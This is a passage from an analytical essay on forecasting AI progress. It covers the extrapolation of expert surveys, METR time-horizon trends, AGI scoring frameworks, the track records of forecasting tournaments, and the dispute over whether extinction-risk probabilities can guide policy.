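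$$\frac{T}{f}$$

years at a constant pace. For 10% in 20 years, that is 200 years, and for 5% it is 400. The typical answers therefore imply a journey of two to four centuries, of which 20 years are over. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates, and maybe a great many centuries.

The research group AI Impacts later extrapolated from the answers in the same way. Its *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) gives a median of 372 years from 2020. This exactly matches a 5% answer from 2012, which implied 380 more years, eight of which had passed by 2020.

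None of the experts who answered the survey in 2012 had noticed acceleration, but four who answered between 2014 and 2016 had, and three of them placed it within the previous five years. The text of AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* mentions only one report of acceleration, although the table below it lists all four.

### What the extrapolation assumes

A linear extrapolation assumes that progress doesn't accelerate. If the distance covered instead doubles every ten years, a field that has covered a fraction *f* needs another $10 \times \log_2(1/f)$ years to reach human level. A field at 5% would need 43 years, instead of the 380 under a linear extrapolation.

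A constant pace also depends on computing power. The computing power available for AI research grew roughly a thousandfold in the 20 years before the survey began. Repeating that growth for 372 years would multiply it by about $10^{56}$, far beyond what is physically possible. So either progress will slow when computing power stops growing this fast, or the last 95% of the distance needs much less extra computing power than a straight line implies.

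Small fractions also make the result unstable. An expert who says 4% implies another 480 years, and one who says 6% implies 313. Probably no one can tell these two fractions apart.

The fractions also require a known end point, and "human level" is vague. Boi Faltings and Henry Kautz both said that constraint satisfaction, the search for solutions that meet a set of conditions, had passed human level 20 years earlier. Peter Norvig said that search engines far surpassed people at recalling facts but still had far to go on deeper questions. Hanson asked about each field as people understood it 20 years before, because anyone looking back can define a field around its successes.

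To get from subfields to AI as a whole, AI Impacts assumed that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. It might come sooner if a few subfields are enough, or later if an essential subfield does not exist yet. If every field in Hanson's list had to reach human level, the date would depend on Husfeldt's answer, which implies a wait of almost 4,000 years or more.

### The 2016 survey

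AI Impacts put a similar question to machine-learning researchers in its 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Respondents considered where their area was when they started working in it, where it was at the time of the survey, and where it would have to be for software to have roughly human-level abilities at the area's tasks. They then estimated what fraction of the distance from the first of these points to the last the area had covered.

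AI Impacts divided each person's years in the area by this fraction, subtracted the years already worked, and subtracted four more to count from 2020. It used 107 of the 111 responses and left out people who said their area had already reached human level.

| Respondents | Number | Median years from 2020 | Implied year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 107 | 36 | 2056 |
| Under 10 years in the area | 69 | 24 | 2044 |
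| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 | 2106 |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 | 2162 |
| Machine learning as a whole | 69 | 32 | 2052 |
| Narrower areas | 70 | 44 | 2064 |

The overall median is about a tenth of the 372 years from Hanson's survey. Experience explains part of the difference, because Hanson asked only people with at least 20 years in their field. But the 2016 group with that much experience had just eight members, so its median of 142 years could easily have been very different.

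Acceleration, which 67% of respondents reported in their area, may be one reason for the effect of experience, since veterans would be averaging over slow early years that newcomers never saw. It probably isn't the whole explanation, though. If ability doubled every five years, the average pace over the past 5 years would be about twice the average over the past 20, so a veteran's extrapolation would be about twice as long as a newcomer's. Counting from 2016, the median is 28 years for the least experienced group and 146 years for the most experienced, a factor of five.

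AI Impacts also suggests that newcomers may overrate recent progress. Or people may choose a fraction without thinking hard about their starting point. A researcher who says 15% after 5 years implies another 24 years from 2020, while one who says 15% after 25 years implies another 138. If everyone tended to say 15%, experienced researchers would seem far more pessimistic than newcomers.

The results for broad and narrow areas are strange too. Human-level machine learning as a whole should arrive no earlier than human-level performance in its typical parts, but the answers put it 12 years earlier. (The two groups add up to 139 people, more than the 107 responses AI Impacts says it used, so the comparison needs some caution anyway.)

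### Why the matching medians prove little

The same survey asked directly how many years it would take until there was a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence. The median answer was 40 years from 2016, or 36 years from 2020, which exactly matches the median from the extrapolated fractions. This is the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two methods on AI.

Both numbers came from the same survey of the same community, so their match is not independent confirmation. If machine-learning researchers in 2016 were too optimistic or too pessimistic about AI, both estimates would share the error.

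The match also depends on which numbers AI Impacts compared. Other ways of asking about human-level machine intelligence gave what it calls "less consistent" answers, and the extrapolated medians range from 24 to 142 years depending on experience. With that many numbers on both sides, some pair was likely to be close.

Two methods can give the same median even when they disagree about individuals. Suppose three researchers' fractions imply 10, 36 and 200 years, and the same three people answer the direct question with 200, 36 and 10. Both medians are 36 years, but the person who seems most optimistic by one method is the most pessimistic by the other.

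Most respondents thought progress in their area was speeding up, which makes the match even harder to interpret. If they expected this to continue, their direct estimates should have been earlier than a straight-line extrapolation of their own fractions. They were not, so perhaps respondents didn't expect the acceleration to last, or they didn't connect the questions. The fractions also concern separate areas, while the direct question concerns machine intelligence in general.

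Only outcomes can validate a forecasting method, and 2056 is 30 years away. The fractions would be hard to score even then, because they give a date without a probability, and the spread between respondents measures how much they disagree, not how unsure each of them is.

### Levels of general AI

In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers led by Morris released the "Levels of AGI" framework, which replaced the single distance to human level with a grid. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI with broadly human abilities. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) summarises the grid, in which one axis separates narrow systems from general ones and the other has six levels of performance, from no AI at level 0 to superhuman AI, which outperforms everyone, at level 5. Level 4 requires a system to match at least the 99th percentile of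 skilled adults. The chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo had reached it as narrow systems, but no general system had.

The grid makes it harder to mistake a system that excels at chess for one that is close to human level overall, but it doesn't predict when AI will reach each level. Percentiles describe the spread of human skill and don't measure how much work AI developers have to do. If most skilled adults perform about equally well at a task, a small improvement could lift a system from level 2, the median skilled adult, to level 4, but the same step could take many years if their skill varies a lot.

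OpenAI's scale, which became public in July 2024, has five levels: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations. An AI at the top level could do the work of an entire organisation. The levels are roles, and one system can partly fill several at once, so it is hard to say when a level begins.

Putting stages in order is not enough to measure how fast AI is progressing. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that claims such as "AI is improving exponentially" need an interval scale, on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. Lewis thinks no such scale exists for AI capability. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) describes the earlier levels as a first step and acknowledges that measuring progress still lacks an empirical basis. It proposes a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities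 that an AGI should match.

### A percentage score for AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten domains, based on a theory that psychologists developed from human intelligence tests, and makes each domain worth 10% of the total score. A system that scores 100% is an AGI.

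On this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%, a gain of 30 points in 29 months. At that pace, AI would gain the remaining 43 points in about 42 months and reach 100% in early 2029. The table applies the same calculation to each domain.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Full marks at the same pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Early 2028 |
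| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | Already reached |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | Already reached |
| Reasoning | 0 | 7 | August 2026 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Late 2032 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Never |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Never |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Early 2029 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Early 2027 |
| Processing speed | 3 | 3 | Never |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **Early 2029** |

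Assuming a constant pace, the same data can give either 2029 or never. Ten of the 30 points came from reading, writing and mathematics, where GPT-5 has no points left to gain, so the total can keep its pace only if other domains speed up. They might well do so, since a score of zero in two models doesn't show that a problem will last, but two models are too few to tell.

The equal weights are also open to question. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects that a system could earn nine points for processing speed while being unable to retain new information, and asks whether anyone could call it generally intelligent. Such a system could in principle score 90%, much as a spacecraft with one immature component can have a high average readiness level.

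The domain scores allow a rough check on Hanson's survey. Extrapolating Cardie's 20% in a straight line gives human-level language processing in 2093, and Kautz's 10% gives 2196. GPT-5 had full marks for reading and writing by 2025. Cardie and Kautz may have had a harder standard in mind than this test, and progress in language was unusually fast. Even so, the straight-line extrapolation seems to have been wrong by many decades for language, the field with the clearest result.

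### The length of task a model can finish

METR's time horizon avoids percentages altogether. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people anywhere from one second to 30 hours. Skilled professionals made over 800 timed attempts. The researchers then gave each AI model about eight tries at each task and fitted the curve

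$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big),$$

where *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes people, and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function *σ* turns any number into a probability, and it equals 50% when *t* equals *h*. The 50% time horizon is therefore *h*.

OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes. Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter, which would put o3's at roughly 22 minutes. The curve of success against task length is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, so o3 would also have about a 20% chance of completing tasks of around nine hours.

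A model with a two-hour horizon may still be unable to do some tasks that people finish in two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling every 207 days on average. Extending this trend, Kwa and colleagues estimated that AI would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) uses the trend to forecast reliability. If the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, it will take two doublings to reach the current 50% horizon, so a model 14 months later should succeed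 80% of the time at tasks a model can now do half the time.

These forecasts handle acceleration better than Hanson's did, because in an exponential trend the number of minutes gained already grows each year, but they still depend on a stable doubling time. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Greenblatt had thought much faster growth was possible, with an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, and took the fact that it didn't happen as evidence about when AGI would arrive.

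The horizon has no natural end point either, so a forecaster who wants to predict when AGI will arrive must decide how long a horizon AGI requires, as Kokotajlo had to do for Automated Coder.

### When models outgrew the tests

In January 2026 the longest measured time horizon was about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls forecasting a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Within weeks, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

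The 95% confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top is more than twelve times the bottom, a gap that corresponds to about two years of progress at the long-run pace. The suite had only 19 software tasks that should take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few failures on long tasks, it is hard to tell from the data at what task length the model's success rate falls to 50%. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

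Cotra's median was above that limit. She had made a clear probabilistic forecast about a number that METR published regularly, but within four months the test could no longer be used to check it. Direct estimates of a proxy therefore fail along with the proxy when models become too capable for it to measure.

In November 2026, METR released a new suite that adds much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026) says in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

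Extending the 207-day trend from o3 would have given about 13 hours by then. The 143-day doubling that Kwa and colleagues found among 2024 models would have given about 31 hours, much closer to a 40-hour week. If 40 hours is right, the horizon will reach a working month around mid-2027 at the recent pace, or around the start of 2028 at the long-run pace. Both dates are before the original range of mid-2028 to mid-2031.

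The comparison is rough, because METR changed the tasks and most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that shift would move a forecast date by a little over four months. If METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, this could distort the doubling time itself, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

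METR also added tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR staff who scored them considered none useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas every model a year earlier was clearly below it. With so few tasks of this kind, it is hard to fit a trend or forecast when models will catch up.

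### From test tasks to real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the people timed for the human baseline were new to them. On a set of METR's own coding issues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, so a task that takes a newcomer two hours might take an experienced employee 7 to 24 minutes.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates from METR's chart with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. For 80% success, the time horizons Naam extrapolated from the chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal puts the companies' own figures at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes for Google.

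Part of this gap may come from tasks that no one could complete. If 15% of the tasks at every length are impossible, a model needs to solve 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, it has no 80% horizon, however capable it is. Naam discusses this objection and another about the benchmark index behind the extrapolated horizons.

For forecasting, the growth of the gap matters more than its size. If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, or about five doublings, real work would lag the chart by around 18 months at the recent pace. But Naam estimates that the gap has roughly tripled since June, which would mean that horizons are doubling much more slowly on real work than on the chart. Kwa and colleagues had found similar trends on the messier and tidier tasks in their suite, though all of those tasks had automatic scoring, and the data ended in early 2025.

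Some forecasters now extrapolate measures that are closer to AI research. Lifland and colleagues extended trends in the quality of models' research judgment, in the share of tasks that Anthropic has automated, and in how much its staff say AI speeds up their work. The simple extrapolations put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The latest date comes from the staff's reports, which Lifland and colleagues think may be too optimistic.

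## The record of direct forecasts of AI milestones

People who forecast a milestone directly don't have to decide what percentage or time horizon it requires. Their forecasts may still be wrong, and checking their calibration takes many forecasts with known outcomes. For AI, the first useful batches of outcomes have arrived only in the past two years.

### Two questions with answers 69 years apart

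*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in one of six leading AI venues. Some respondents forecast when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast when machines would be able to do the same for every *occupation*. Both groups were told to consider what would be feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

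| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

These answers are hard to reconcile because occupations consist of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is unclear what would be left for a surgeon to do. The second milestone should therefore arrive no later than the first, but the forecast for it is 69 years later. The researchers assigned questions at random, so the gap is unlikely to be due to one group of respondents being more sceptical.

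Grace and colleagues suggest several other explanations for the gap. Only the people forecasting tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but this could explain the whole gap only if the people forecasting occupations expected an enormous disruption. The people forecasting occupations first considered four particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and then named a job that would be among the last to become automatable, for which the most common category was computing and mathematics. Thinking about hard cases may have made them more cautious. Some may also have thought about adoption despite instructions not to.

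A second wording effect appeared within the task question. Half the respondents gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%, while the other half gave the chance at fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. Answers to the first version put a 50% chance 17 years away, and answers to the second put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they weight them equally. They fit a curve to each person's three answers and average the curves. The average reaches 50% in 2047.

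The forecast of when AI could do every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, in a year that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Both wording effects are larger than that change. The 2016 estimates of fractional progress agreed with direct forecasts only when the forecasting question was about tasks.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers about tasks and occupations. That is a sensible hedge when we don't know which question respondents understood better, but it can't make the answers consistent. If the two questions describe the same event, at most one of the forecasts can be calibrated.

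### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the participants as superforecasters and experts on existential risks. Together they made forecasts on 172 questions, 38 of which now have answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows that participants assigned low probabilities to AI progress that later occurred.

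| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

AI systems reached the Olympiad gold-medal level in July 2025, so a forecast of 2.3% has a Brier score of 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible. Four misses in the same direction are stronger evidence than one, but weaker than four independent misses would be, because rapid progress in language models contributed to all of them.

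The forecasters who underestimated AI progress overestimated progress in climate technology. The median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. They also expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper than it was. Adjusting all their technology forecasts to assume faster progress would therefore have improved the AI forecasts and made the climate forecasts worse.

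Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of the group's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the medians still did not clearly beat trend extrapolation. The simple rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly, although predicting no change would have been a serious mistake on the AI benchmarks.

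### The expert panel

The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of what experts and the public believe about AI (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The panel includes more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters.

In spring 2026, panellists forecast when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100, and a median date of 2050 if it happens at all.

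Because the forecast is conditional, someone who holds both median views gives only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%). That person's unconditional chance would reach 50% in the late 2050s, judging by the experts' 75% point of 2065. This is about a decade later than the 2047 date from the 2023 survey, even though the panel's definition leaves out physical work and allows higher costs. The panel includes economists and policy specialists as well as computer scientists, which may explain part of the difference.

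Panellists also rated how important AI would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Averaging levels assumes that they are evenly spaced, which is also a problem with averaging technology readiness levels. The share of experts who considered level 8 most likely, which doesn't depend on that assumption, rose from 38% to 53%.

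#### A share of votes is not a probability

In the panel's first survey, participants read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. They then predicted what percentage of panellists would choose each as the best match for what had happened. The average prediction for the rapid scenario was 23%, and the institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, Bouchard (2025) objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A forecaster who is 99% sure that 30% of the panel will choose a scenario should answer 30%, and so should one who is only 51% sure.

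titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, works through what a careful respondent would do. Let *p* be the chance of rapid progress, *a* the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and *b* the share that would choose it otherwise. The institute scores this question by squared error, so the best answer is the expected share:

$$s = pa + (1-p)b.$$

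Anyone who wants to recover *p* needs to know *a* and *b*, and the institute didn't ask for them. The same answer of 23% is consistent with very different beliefs:

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" if it isn't | Implied chance of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

Respondents may not have reasoned this way at all. One superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and titotal suspects that many others did too.

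The institute corrected the wording of its report but defended the question. It argued that by 2030 people may disagree about which scenario came true, whereas anyone can count votes, and that the panel's collective judgment is more trustworthy than one expert's. titotal accepts that scoreable questions are valuable and proposes asking for the probability of rapid progress as well. That seems the better design, and it would have required one more question. The error affected only one of 18 questions, so it doesn't undermine the panel's other forecasts.

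Bouchard originally objected that the slow scenario already assumed a lot of progress, such as robots that load dishwashers, and might have pushed respondents towards faster forecasts. A report author replied that respondents only had to choose the best match, and that some thought the slow scenario had already happened. The slow scenario's software requirement, that AI can do about half of freelance coding jobs that take a person eight hours, looks much less ambitious now that models can finish tasks of about a working week. The objection about household robots is still reasonable.

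### Forecasts with known outcomes

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares AI progress in 2025 with the median forecasts of 421 people surveyed around the start of that year. The respondents were mostly junior AI professionals, and half of all respondents expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030.

| Measure | At the time | Median forecast | Result | Forecast was |
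|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is an expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
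| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | Too high |

The benchmark forecasts were good, considering how much the scores rose. OpenAI's o3 raised the FrontierMath score to 24% and the SWE-bench score to 71.7% around the time of the survey, so some forecasters could take those results into account.

The revenue forecast started from an outdated figure. Epoch AI calculates that revenue at the start was actually about $6.4 billion and that many respondents expected it to double or triple in a year. Tripling $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion, still far below the revenue eventually reached.

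If median forecasts are calibrated, about half of the results should be above them. Five of the seven results here were, which is unremarkable for so few questions, especially since several depend on the same models.

The same people also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official risk levels for its models: 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three, so these forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI removed the category.

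#### Forecasts tested in 2026

Forecasters on the site Metaculus estimated how many problems from FrontierMath's list of unsolved research problems AI would have solved by the start of May 2026. They gave a probability of 29.3% to two problems and 8.1% to more than two, leaving 62.6% for the correct answer, one or none. To the extent that they were wrong, they slightly overestimated the number solved.

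When the spring survey opened, the longest 80% time horizon METR had measured was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. Within weeks, and before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos. Unless progress almost stopped for the remaining seven months, the median forecasts would be too low.

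The median expert also gave a 50% chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Reaching eight hours from Mythos's score takes 1.4 doublings, which would happen by early 2027 at the long-run doubling time of 207 days. The superforecasters' median of 2028 is closer to the trend but still implies that progress will slow.

The largest surprise was in mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave AI a 50% chance of being able to solve a long-standing problem like these within 27 years. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*

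A year earlier, the panel had forecast whether AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gives experts' estimates of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. People with high estimates often cited a statement by Google DeepMind's chief executive in January 2025 that a solution might be a year to a year and a half away. Some with low estimates noted that models solved under 10% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of that tier, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

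The panel's question requires the Clay Institute to recognise the solution, which takes at least two years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland says he gave 2% for 2027 mainly because of this rule. He gave 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median.

The scores for 2027 therefore depend on which event counts:

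| Forecast for 2027 | Score if Clay's recognition counts | Score if OpenAI's solution counts |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert, 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Mayland, 2% | 0.0004 | 0.96 |

Both forecasts will look excellent under the official rules. Mayland's 2% was a sound answer to the question, but it would have badly misled anyone who took it as an estimate of when AI could do the mathematics.

Other forecasts of this milestone have similar complications. The Metaculus question *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. Its 17 forecasters had a median date of December 2035. A larger group gave a 38% chance on the question posed by isinlor (2020), in *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*

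#### Early surprises can mislead

A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can resolve "yes" in 2026, but it usually can't resolve "no" until 2030. Suppose forecasters correctly give each of 100 events a 30% chance of happening within five years, and the events that do happen are spread evenly over that period. After one year, about six questions will have resolved "yes" and none will have resolved "no", so scoring only the resolved questions would make it look as if events given a 30% chance always happen.

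*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) measures this bias in 435,259 Metaculus forecasts on 2,018 events. Only 35 events resolved ahead of schedule, but including them raised the observed frequency of events by 1.47 percentage points for the same forecasts. The bias would be larger in a sample with more early resolutions.

The Navier–Stokes solution is weaker evidence against forecasters than it appears, because nobody can yet score most of the AI events they expected by 2030 or 2040. This bias toward events that happen early doesn't affect forecasts of a benchmark score on a fixed date, which people can check whether they were too high or too low.

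Even those forecasts come from different groups, so it is hard to tell whether accuracy depends more on who is forecasting or on how far ahead they forecast. The people who predicted 2025 benchmark results well were looking only a year ahead and were unusually optimistic about AI. The tournament forecasters were less optimistic, looked further ahead, and missed by more. Neither group has made enough independent forecasts of AI milestones to count as calibrated.

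Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that prominent AI forecasters have a much better record on capabilities than on politics, economics and culture. In Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, for example, most of the technical predictions were right, but most of the political ones were wrong. A good record on benchmarks may therefore be little reason to trust forecasts of how AI will affect society.

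### Can extinction probabilities guide policy?

Respondents to the 2023 survey also estimated the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the version of the question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* cites resulting headlines that reported a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The question was broader than those headlines because it also covered disempowerment that humanity could survive.

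The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the main case against using such numbers in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They consider three ways to estimate a probability. Forecasters can count similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents, but no past events are similar enough to extinction by AI. Forecasters could also calculate from an established theory, but there isn't one for this risk. That leaves subjective judgment, and nobody has shown that people are good at judging events of this kind. Narayanan and Kapoor add that governments must justify restricting citizens' freedom, and that a number reasonable people can reject isn't a sufficient justification. They prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates.

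The tournament supports part of their argument. Participants' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so their short-term records can't show whose estimate of extinction risk to believe. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of debate barely changed either side's views.

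Wording can also change these answers enormously. Bouchard cites a 2023 survey by the institute that asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100. People who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. That was 750,000 times the median of 1 in 15 million among people who answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the chance of dying from lightning.

Grace, who led the AI researcher survey, answers this objection in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She knows of only one study with this result, and nobody has shown that the tiny numbers are more reliable. People who meant 0.0001% but felt they had to type a whole number would probably have typed 0 or 1, not 5. She also found the same 5% median among researchers who had thought little about the social effects of very advanced AI, so worried activists probably didn't produce that median. These are good reasons to think that many researchers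 are concerned, but they don't show that the true chance is close to 5%.

Grace's broader reply is that guessing is unavoidable. A government deciding whether to regulate a technology has to guess how it will develop, and if it rejects researchers' estimates, it will rely on somebody's unstated ones. The survey also refutes the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. Grace still treats the numbers as rough estimates and thinks the right response is often to do further analysis rather than act on the exact figures.

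Both sides could accept a rough number when a decision doesn't depend on its exact value. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a catastrophe valued at $10 trillion. It is worth buying if the chance is above

$$\frac{\$1\text{ billion}}{0.5 \times \$10\text{ trillion}} = 0.02\%.$$

People who believe the chance is 1% and people who believe it is 10% should both buy it. But a 5% chance would justify buying it and a 1 in 15 million chance would not, so if wording alone can move people between those answers, the survey can't settle even this easy case. Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for robust policies doesn't completely avoid the problem, because someone still has to decide which range of risks to consider.

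Outcomes can't settle such disagreements in time. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a set of independent disasters a 1% chance and another gives each a 0.01% chance. It would take about 300 cases without a disaster to give strong evidence against the first forecaster, because a 1% chance per case implies a 95% chance of at least one disaster in 300 cases. Extinction forecasts can't be tested this way, because extinction can happen only once and would leave nobody to score them.

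Better forecasters won't remove this limit. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, but says researchers still need to learn how far this success extends to other types of question. For extinction, there are no past outcomes on which to test either human or AI forecasters.

Forecasts of smaller harms are easier to score. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panellists forecast losses from cybercrime, the chance of a smaller AI disaster, and the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. In a few years, researchers will be able to compare the cybercrime forecasts with actual losses. If those forecasts prove accurate, that would be a reason to trust the same panellists about the following year's losses, but the tournament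 gives little reason to extend that trust to their estimates of catastrophe.

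## Capability thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks

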